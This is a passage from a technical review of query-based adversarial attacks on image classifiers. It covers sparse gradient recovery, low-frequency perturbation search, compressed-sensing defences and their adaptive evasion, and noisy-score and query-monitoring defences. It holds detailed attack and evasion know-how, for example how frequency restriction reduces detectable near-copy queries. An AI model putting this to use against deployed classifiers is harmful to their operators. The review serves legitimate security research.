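In the attack experiment, Yuan and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would fool a classifier on ten CIFAR-10 images of the same class. The perturbation could change at most 60 of the 3,072 values, by any amount that stayed within the valid pixel range. Each gradient estimate used ten random directions, and the budget was 60 loss evaluations per image, or 600 in total. The theorem for the 2022 method would have required at least 546 directions, even if the best perturbation had only one non-zero value.

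The table gives the number of wrong labels in the paper's image grids for two of the four classes. The full-gradient method estimates the gradient on all ten images at every step. VR-SZHT and SARAH-SZHT are two other methods that reuse earlier estimates.

| Method | Airplanes fooled | Birds fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 2022 method | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| VR-SZHT | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
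| SAGA-SZHT | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| SARAH-SZHT | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

According to the text, SARAH-SZHT fooled the classifier on seven airplane images, but the grid shows six. SAGA-SZHT reached the lowest loss on airplanes but succeeded on fewer images than the 2022 method. The experiment used ten images per class and a different method did best each time, so it cannot show that the stored estimates improve the attack.

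Yuan and colleagues thresholded pixel values, but the same procedure would work on DCT amplitudes, where it would enforce the frequency-sparse perturbation that Li and colleagues assumed for PPBA.

### Low frequencies in 2025 and 2026

Several recent attacks still search only low frequencies, without solving a sparse-recovery problem. *GSBAᴷ* (2025) describes a score-based attack on a model's K highest-ranked labels rather than only the first. The attack draws its noise from a block of low DCT frequencies, as Guo did in 2018. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the block has 9,408 dimensions, the same number as in QEBA-F.

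*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a label-only attack that measures how strongly the frequencies vary in the clean image, then draws the first perturbation's amplitudes from Gaussian distributions with the same variances. This perturbation is therefore mostly low-frequency, like the image itself, but has no sharp cut-off. Constructing it requires no queries or training data. The attack can also confine its changes to the low-frequency part of a wavelet transform, which has fewer settings to choose than a block-by-block DCT.

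*AdvSplat* (2026) applies the idea beyond classifiers, to models that build a three-dimensional scene from photographs. It divides each photograph into blocks, applies the DCT to every block and changes only the lowest frequencies in each. Unlike PPBA's cosine waves, which extend over the whole image, the resulting patterns are local, so the attacker can adjust one region without affecting the others. However, the search dimension grows with the number of blocks, so the attack can keep only a few frequencies in each.

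## How the sparsity assumptions fare on trained and defended classifiers

Recovering a gradient from few queries works only if a few of its entries account for most of its norm. There is little direct evidence that classifiers meet this condition. Cai and colleagues provide some in the ZORO paper by plotting the sorted gradient entries for their ImageNet attack.

### Sorted gradients from 1,000 variables

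For these plots, Cai and colleagues took 100 random points and computed the gradient at each within a random 1,000-dimensional subspace. They found that the sorted entries fell off quickly and concluded that the gradients are highly compressible. The subspace presumably consisted of 1,000 randomly chosen pixel values, as in the attack, since slopes along random mixtures of pixels would look like Gaussian noise whatever the gradient was.

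Entries sorted by decreasing magnitude always fall, so only the steepness of the fall is evidence of sparsity. Among 1,000 independent Gaussian numbers, the largest in magnitude is typically about five times the 500th. If the i-th largest entry were proportional to 1/i, that ratio would be 500, and ZORO's theory requires even faster decay.

Ilyas and colleagues had found no significant sparsity in the full gradients of Inception-v3 on 5,000 photographs. The two findings are compatible if the decay is moderate. For example, a double-exponential distribution produces more large values than a Gaussian one. If the entries follow it, the largest of 1,000 is about ten times the 500th largest, which looks like a clear decay. But the largest tenth of the entries hold only about 60 per cent of the gradient's squared length, and in a gradient with 268,203 entries that tenth is almost 27,000.

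The plots also cannot show how sparsity changes with dimension. Cai and colleagues put the full problem at 65,536 dimensions, so each sample covered 1.5 per cent of it. If 50 of the 1,000 sampled entries account for most of the sample's length, about 3,300 entries probably do so in the full gradient. The sparsity s then grows in proportion to d, and so does ZORO's query count s ln(d/s). Recovery would still take about a seventh as many queries as finite differences in this example, but it would lose the promised logarithmic dependence on dimension. Testing whether sparsity grows this way would require the same plot for 1,000, 10,000 and all 65,536 variables.

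The evidence on curvature has the same limitation. Cai and colleagues sorted the second derivatives within 1,000-dimensional subspaces and inferred from their fast decay that H, the bound on the sum of their absolute values, is small. A subspace of 1,000 variables has a million second derivatives, while the full problem has 4.3 billion. If interactions between different pixels make up most of the sum, the full sum is about 4,300 times the sampled one. Since ZORO's noise floor grows with √H, it would be about 66 times as high as an estimate from the sample.

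The sampled subspaces resemble the ones in the attack, which worked on 2,000 random pixels at a time. The plots therefore support keeping a few entries from each group of pixels, as ZORO does, more strongly than they support recovering a whole gradient at once.

### Kinks and clipping

ZORO's error bound requires a loss with second derivatives everywhere. Many image classifiers, including Inception-v3 and the ResNets, use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, u) for an input u. As long as the same units stay active, the network's raw class scores are linear functions of the pixels. When a unit switches on or off, the gradient jumps and the second derivative does not exist. The margin loss also has kinks, because it subtracts the highest score among the other classes, and the class with that score can change.

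A single unit shows the effect on a measured slope. Suppose the loss is max(0, u) and u is −0.001, so the gradient is 0. A probe of one brightness step, 1/255, moves u to about 0.0029 and gives a measured slope of 0.75. With a probe a tenth as long, u stays negative and the measured slope is exactly 0. The error vanishes once the probe is too short to reach the kink, whereas for a smooth loss it would shrink in proportion to the probe size.

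An image file cannot store such a short probe. Changing all 150,528 values by one brightness step gives a probe with an l2 length of 1.5, compared with about 2.0 for the adversarial perturbations in Guo's white-box test. A probe of that length probably switches many units. Their errors may partly cancel, since each unit has only a small effect on the scores, but the theorem does not cover this case. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks usually replace the ReLU with a smooth function, which removes the kinks it causes but not those from the margin loss.

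Limits on pixel values can also violate a condition of ZORO's proof. A white pixel cannot get brighter, so a probe with the sign +1 leaves it unchanged and one with the sign −1 darkens it. The attacker knows this and can record the changes as 0 and −1 in the sensing matrix, but the columns for two white pixels then resemble each other. Each column contains 0 and −1 about equally often, and after rescaling to length 1 their inner product is about 0.5. The restricted isometry constant κ_2, and therefore κ_4s, is then at least about 0.5, whereas the proof requires κ_4s to be at most 0.3843. Any photograph with a white sky or a black border has many pixels at these limits.

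The attacker can avoid the problem by first moving every pixel value at the limit of the valid range one brightness step inwards and measuring the gradient there. Probes of one step then stay within the range, and the signs remain balanced. Constraints on the perturbation itself are harder to fit into the theory, which covers them only when the gradient is exactly sparse. Cai and colleagues report excellent performance with gradients that are only compressible, but the experiment they cite is a portfolio problem rather than an attack.

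### Gradients near an optimum

Cai and colleagues also observed that gradients become less compressible as the search approaches the best solution. This can happen because the search follows the gradient's largest entries and shrinks them, which reduces the sparsity the method depends on. Suppose a gradient is (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so the first entry holds 97 per cent of the squared length. The search reduces the loss mainly along that entry. Once the entry has shrunk to 0.1, all four entries are equal and each holds 25 per cent.

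AdaZORO, which raises s when the fit is poor, used 40 to 72 non-zero entries out of 225 (18 to 32 per cent) in the portfolio problem. An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as the margin turns negative, so it may stop early enough to avoid most of this loss of sparsity. An attacker who then shrinks the perturbation, or who needs a particular label, has to search for longer. ZORO-FA's effective sparsity assumes one decay rate for every point on the path, so it would have to reflect the slowest decay.

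### High, low or dependent on the dataset

Low-frequency attacks save queries if a known frequency band contains more than its proportional share of the gradient, which is a weaker condition than sparsity. But researchers disagree about which frequencies adversarial perturbations occupy. According to *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020), both white-box and black-box attacks mainly target high-frequency components. The paper argues that this happens because ordinary networks rely more on high frequencies, while robust networks rely on low-frequency features, which are harder to disturb.

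Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, object that most experiments behind the high-frequency view used the small images of CIFAR-10. They compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet and its smaller derivative TinyImageNet, mostly using ResNet-18 networks. For each dataset they trained one network normally and one adversarially, then attacked both under an l∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other two. They computed the gradient of the highest class score with respect to the perturbation, applied the DCT and averaged the result over the validation images.

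On CIFAR-10, the normally trained network responded mainly to higher frequencies, and adversarial training shifted its response to lower ones. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the normally trained networks' response was already concentrated in the low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated it further. Maiya and colleagues saw similar behaviour with other architectures, other image sizes and l2 attacks, so they conclude that the dataset determines which frequencies the perturbations occupy.

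They also confined attacks to one of 64 frequencies at a time and measured how often the network still classified images correctly. High-frequency attacks succeeded more often against normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, while low-frequency attacks succeeded more often against adversarially trained ones. On the other two datasets, adversarial training made the network more robust at every frequency but did not reverse the trend.

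Maiya and colleagues also removed frequencies from the training images. They divided the 64 frequencies into four bands and trained 36 networks per dataset, using nine removal rates for each band. Removing 90 per cent of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest band had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. An ImageNet classifier evidently learns much more from low frequencies than a CIFAR-10 classifier does, which is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency mask not helping on CIFAR-10.

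*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes the pattern to the model as well as the dataset. Averaged over about 2,000 perturbations, a network that relies more on low frequencies also has perturbations more concentrated there. Normally trained networks use both low and high frequencies, and perturbations in either range fooled them. The disagreement with Maiya and colleagues is partly one of emphasis, since their own CIFAR-10 results changed with the training method.

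Researchers also disagree about whether training on low-frequency perturbations makes a network robust to them. Yin and colleagues claimed in 2019 that it does not, but Maiya and colleagues point out that this claim was based on added noise rather than adversarial perturbations. They trained 64 networks per dataset, each against perturbations at a single frequency, and the networks resisted attacks at the frequencies they were trained on, including low ones. Training at middle and high frequencies protected against a broader range of attacks than training at low ones.

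Much of the dispute disappears when a frequency band's total share of the gradient is distinguished from its share per frequency. If the lowest 1 per cent of frequencies holds 10 per cent of the gradient's squared length, then 90 per cent lies elsewhere, but a random direction within the band still captures, on average, ten times as much of the squared length as a random direction in the full space. Li, Xu and colleagues found such a pattern for QEBA, with up to a quarter of the squared length in a sixteenth of the dimensions. An attacker who has the gradient may therefore put most of a perturbation outside the low frequencies, while an attacker who has to search does best within them.

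Maiya and colleagues' maps do not give the share needed for this calculation, because they show the averages after histogram equalisation, which makes small differences visible but hides their size. Maiya and colleagues also count 33 of the 64 frequencies as "low", which is about half of the spectrum. PPBA's 1,500 amplitudes are 1 per cent of a 224 by 224 image and correspond roughly to the lowest of the 64 frequencies alone. The maps support a preference for low frequencies on ImageNet, but not a particular cut-off.

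An average over many images also cannot show whether each gradient is sparse. If each image's gradient had ten large amplitudes, but at different frequencies from image to image, the average would look smooth. The l∞ attacks make sparsity even harder to judge, because they keep only the sign of each pixel's change. Taking the sign of a cosine wave turns it into a square wave, which has about 81 per cent of its squared length at the original frequency and the rest at higher ones.

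There is less evidence on architectures. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 resisted the attacks better than older networks did. This may be because less of their gradient lies in the frequencies or patterns the attacks search, or because a perturbation has to be larger to succeed. Success rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

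### Separating an image from an error

Some defenders have used sparse recovery to undo an attack. They assume that the image is sparse in frequency and the perturbation is sparse in pixels, and try to split the attacked image into those two parts. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, developed this defence against attackers who can change up to t pixels, each by any amount.

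Let y be one colour channel of the attacked image, with n pixels, and let c be the DCT amplitudes of the original channel. Then

y = Ψᵀc + δ

where c has about s large entries and δ has at most t non-zero ones. There are 2n unknowns and only n readings, which makes this a compressed-sensing problem with the sensing matrix [Ψᵀ, I], where I is the identity matrix. Bafna and colleagues solve it by iterative hard thresholding, which repeats two operations:

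1. Subtract the current estimate of δ from y, apply the DCT and keep the s largest amplitudes.
2. Subtract the image with those amplitudes from y and keep the t largest pixel differences as the new estimate of δ.

If an attacker raises the first pixel of a flat four-pixel row, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), to 0.9, the defender sees y = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). With s = 1 and t = 1, the component of y with the largest amplitude is a flat row at 0.6. Subtracting it leaves (0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1), so the first estimate of the perturbation is 0.3 at the first pixel. Removing that from y gives (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the next flat row is at 0.525. This reduces the error in the row's brightness from 0.1 to 0.025. Each further round of updating the two estimates in turn divides the error by four.

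The method works because a vector with few non-zero frequencies cannot be concentrated on a few pixels. Each cosine wave is spread over the image, and its squared value at any pixel is at most B/n, where B is 4 for the two-dimensional DCT. A combination of s waves with total length 1 therefore has a squared value of at most Bs/n at each pixel, and its squared values over any t pixels sum to at most Bst/n. If Bst/n is small, the image and the perturbation are nearly perpendicular, so one cannot be mistaken for the other.

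s and t must be limited. A row of 16 pixels with equal spikes at every fourth position has four non-zero pixels and exactly four non-zero Fourier amplitudes, so nobody could tell whether it is an image without a perturbation or a perturbation on a black image. Here s and t are both 4 and n is 16, so s · t equals n.

### The sparsity limit

Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, worked out the constants. They also noticed that the theorem as Bafna and colleagues printed it lacked a necessary condition, that t be at most of the order of n/s, although the lemma behind it included the condition. Let c_s be c with all but its s largest entries set to zero, and let

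ρ = √(27Bst/n)

If ρ is below 1, the estimate ĉ after T rounds satisfies

‖ĉ − c_s‖₂ ≤ ρ^T · √(‖c_s‖₂² + ‖δ‖₂²) + τ‖c − c_s‖₂

where τ = √3 · √(1 + 2√(Bst/n)) / (1 − ρ). The first term vanishes as the rounds continue, and the second depends only on the part of the image outside its s largest amplitudes. The size of the perturbation therefore stops mattering, which is a strong guarantee against an attacker who can turn a pixel fully black or white.

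The limit on sparsity is severe. With B = 4, ρ is below 1 only if s · t is less than n/108. For a 28 by 28 image, that is about 7, so if the image takes seven amplitudes to describe, the defender can guarantee the removal of at most one changed pixel. For one colour channel of a 224 by 224 image, the limit is about 464, so an image that needs 500 amplitudes has no guarantee against even one changed pixel.

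The table compares this limit with three tests. Bafna and colleagues ran two of them, one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Their attacker changed 30 pixels using JSMA, a white-box method that picks pixels by their effect on the class scores. For the third test, Dhaliwal and Hambrook enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 125 by 125 pixels and let the attacker change one pixel. The last three columns give the classifier's accuracy.

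| Test | s · t | Limit on s · t | Original | Attacked | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 pixels | 1,200 | 7 | 98.7% | 41.0% | 86.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 pixels | 1,050 | 7 | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| Enlarged CIFAR-10, one pixel | 275 | 144 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 71.8% |

Recovery worked well in all three, but the theorem with B = 4 covers none of them. If the defender puts the pixels in one row and applies a one-dimensional DCT, B is 2 and the limit for the one-pixel test rises to 289. The theorem then just covers that test, with ρ = 0.97, but τ is about 80, so the bound allows an error about 80 times as large as the part of the image left out. Dhaliwal and Hambrook suggest that the restricted isometry property may hold for most vectors even where it fails for some. That would explain the results on ordinary attacks, but an attacker could look for the vectors where the property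 fails.

Larger images are harder to defend because they need more amplitudes, so for ImageNet, Bafna and colleagues dealt only with the adversarial patch, a round sticker that makes classifiers label an image as a toaster. The patch has to be about 80 pixels wide to work, so it covers about 5,000 of the image's 50,176 pixels. Since the changed pixels are next to each other, the defender can test each block of the image in turn and choose the one whose removal leaves the sparsest remainder. For a ResNet-50 tested on 700 photographs, the patch reduced accuracy from 76.4 to 12.0 per cent, and the defence raised it to 59.7 per cent.

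### When the perturbation is also low-frequency

Separation fails if the perturbation is sparse in the same basis as the image. Let δ = Ψᵀv, where v has a few non-zero amplitudes. The attacked image is then

y = Ψᵀc + Ψᵀv

and the sensing matrix becomes [Ψᵀ, Ψᵀ]. If the attacker adds 0.4 to an amplitude of 1, the reading is 1.4, and any split of 1.4 into two numbers fits it. In terms of the restricted isometry property, adding a pattern to the image and subtracting it from the perturbation leaves the readings unchanged, so the lower bound fails with one non-zero amplitude in each part. No better algorithm can repair this, because the readings do not contain the missing information.

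In the row of four pixels, an attacker who raises all four pixels from 0.5 to 0.9 changes only the first amplitude, from 1 to 1.8. Hard thresholding keeps that amplitude, which accounts for the whole row, and so returns the attacked row unchanged. A PPBA perturbation likewise lies in the 1,500 lowest frequencies, where photographs have most of their large amplitudes, so a defender who keeps those amplitudes also keeps most of the perturbation.

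In Li and colleagues' white-box test, low-frequency perturbations fooled every network, which suggests that enough harmful perturbations remain. Those networks were not trained on compressed images, as a defended network would be, so the test does not show whether the same is true of Bafna and colleagues' full defence. Their threat model also excludes low-frequency perturbations, because a smooth wave changes nearly every pixel.

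Dhaliwal and Hambrook extended the defence to attackers with l2 and l∞ budgets, but the guarantees for these attacks are much weaker. Under an l2 budget η, they minimise the l1 norm of the amplitudes and prove that the result is within 6η of the original. The attacked image is already within η of the original, so the bound doesn't rule out recovery making the error six times as large.

Their bound for l∞ budgets is 6√s times the perturbation's largest DCT amplitude. It is useful when the perturbation is spread thinly over all frequencies. A constant shift of every pixel concentrates its entire l2 norm in one amplitude, so the bound is 6√s times that norm. The worst case for the defender is thus the frequency-sparse perturbation that PPBA searches for. In tests with random noise, the actual errors were far below the bounds. On CIFAR-10 with l2-bounded noise, for example, the average error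 was 17.5 and the average bound about 333. These tests are weak evidence about perturbations chosen to survive recovery.

### A defence that works in frequency

Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav (2021) recognise in *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images* that earlier recovery defences neglect low-frequency attacks. They model the perturbation as an error in the amplitudes and aim to counter both low- and high-frequency attacks. Their defence, CAD, chooses among four recovery methods: CoSaMP and three versions of l1 minimisation with different error tolerances. It tries a method, checks whether what remains of the image looks like the type of attack the method is meant for, and raises or lowers the probability of using that method again.

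Modelling the error in frequency does not make it separable from the image. CAD's sensing matrix is a square orthogonal transform, which preserves every length and so satisfies the restricted isometry property perfectly. With this matrix, CoSaMP computes the amplitudes of the attacked image and keeps the s largest. The l1 methods move every amplitude towards zero by the same amount and set the small ones to zero. All four methods can remove a perturbation made of many small amplitudes, but they preserve changes to large ones. If the attacker changes an amplitude from 10 to 10.5, CoSaMP returns 10.5, and an l1 method with a threshold of 0.2 returns 10.3 instead of the 9.8 it would return for the original.

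Gupta and colleagues tested CAD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, keeping 80 of 784 amplitudes and 300 of 1,024 per colour. PGD, an iterative white-box attack, reduced accuracy to zero on both. Recovery raised it to 99.75 per cent on MNIST and 76.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, where accuracy without an attack was 84.4 per cent. They reported that, against the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10, CAD reached 78.7 per cent and Dhaliwal and Hambrook's defence reached 49.4 per cent.

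They did not test low-frequency attacks, arguing that images in both datasets are too small to have a wide range of frequencies. CAD's central claim, that it handles low-frequency perturbations, therefore remains untested.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

Gupta and colleagues computed their adversarial images against the classifier without recovery and then applied the recovery step, so the attacks did not take the defence into account. Two results reflect this. On MNIST, accuracy was higher under PGD (99.75 per cent) than on unattacked images (98.45 per cent), and PGD, with 40 steps, did less damage than the one-step method FGSM, which reduced accuracy to 93.9 per cent. An iterative attack on the complete system should normally be at least as strong as a one-step attack.

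The comparison with adversarially trained networks has the same flaw. Gupta and colleagues list 45.8 per cent accuracy for such a network on CIFAR-10 under PGD, against 76.0 per cent for CAD. Attacks on an adversarially trained network use the defending network's own gradients, unlike the attacks on CAD, so the two figures measure different things.

Bafna and colleagues argued that gradient attacks would be difficult even for an attacker who knows about the recovery step, because hard thresholding cannot be differentiated, and that starting the recovery from random values would make its output unpredictable. Score-based and label-only attacks don't need derivatives of the defence, because they query the complete system. Under the paper's own theorem, recovery converges to nearly the same image from any starting point, so the random start can have a large effect only where the theorem doesn't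 apply and the defence has no guarantee.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) evaluates thirteen published defences, including Bafna and colleagues', and reports that attacks tailored to each defence got past all of them. A simple attack on the recovery step would change only amplitudes that are already large in the photograph. As long as these remain among the s largest, recovery keeps the change, and the attacker can compute gradients as though the step were not there. Such an attack would show that the defence does not work against l2 or l∞ budgets, but it would not refute Bafna and colleagues' theorem, because it changes more pixels than the theorem allows. An attacker who stays within that limit has to find t pixels whose changes survive the thresholding, and the theorem rules this out only when s · t is very small.

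### Adversarial training, noisy scores and monitored queries

Adversarial training makes every perturbation harder to find, but it does not necessarily remove the advantage of low frequencies. In Maiya and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, it improved robustness across the spectrum and concentrated the network's response at lower frequencies. An attacker would then need a larger perturbation, but a low-frequency band would contain a larger share of the gradient than in a normally trained network. On CIFAR-10, an attacker might have to search high frequencies against a normally trained network and low frequencies against an adversarially trained one.

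Other defences, such as those of Fu and colleagues and of Javeri and colleagues, make the returned scores less useful. Random noise, for example, can mislead an attacker who compares scores, as PPBA does. Suppose a good step lowers the margin by 0.002 and the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each margin. The attacker then recognises the step as good only 56 per cent of the time. Repeating both queries 50 times and averaging the results raises this to 84 per cent if the noise is new each time, but does not help if the same image always gets the same noise.

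Such noise affects a low-frequency search less than a search of the full space. If 1 per cent of the frequencies holds 10 per cent of the gradient's squared length, a random step within the band changes the loss about 3.2 times as much as a step of the same length in the full space, so the attacker needs a tenth as many repetitions. Sparse recovery has no similar advantage, because noise in the slopes raises ZORO's noise floor in every basis.

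An operator who compares incoming images can still detect an attack that restricts its frequencies. Under an l2 budget of 5, all of PPBA's queries lie within 5 of the original photograph and within 10 of each other, while two unrelated photographs whose pixel values typically differ by 0.3 are about 116 apart. ZORO's probes are also close together, about 2 apart when the probe size is one brightness step. Restricting the frequencies helps the attacker only by reducing the number of near-copies it has to send. An operator who also withholds the classifier's scores removes much of that benefit, because label-only attacks need far more queries.
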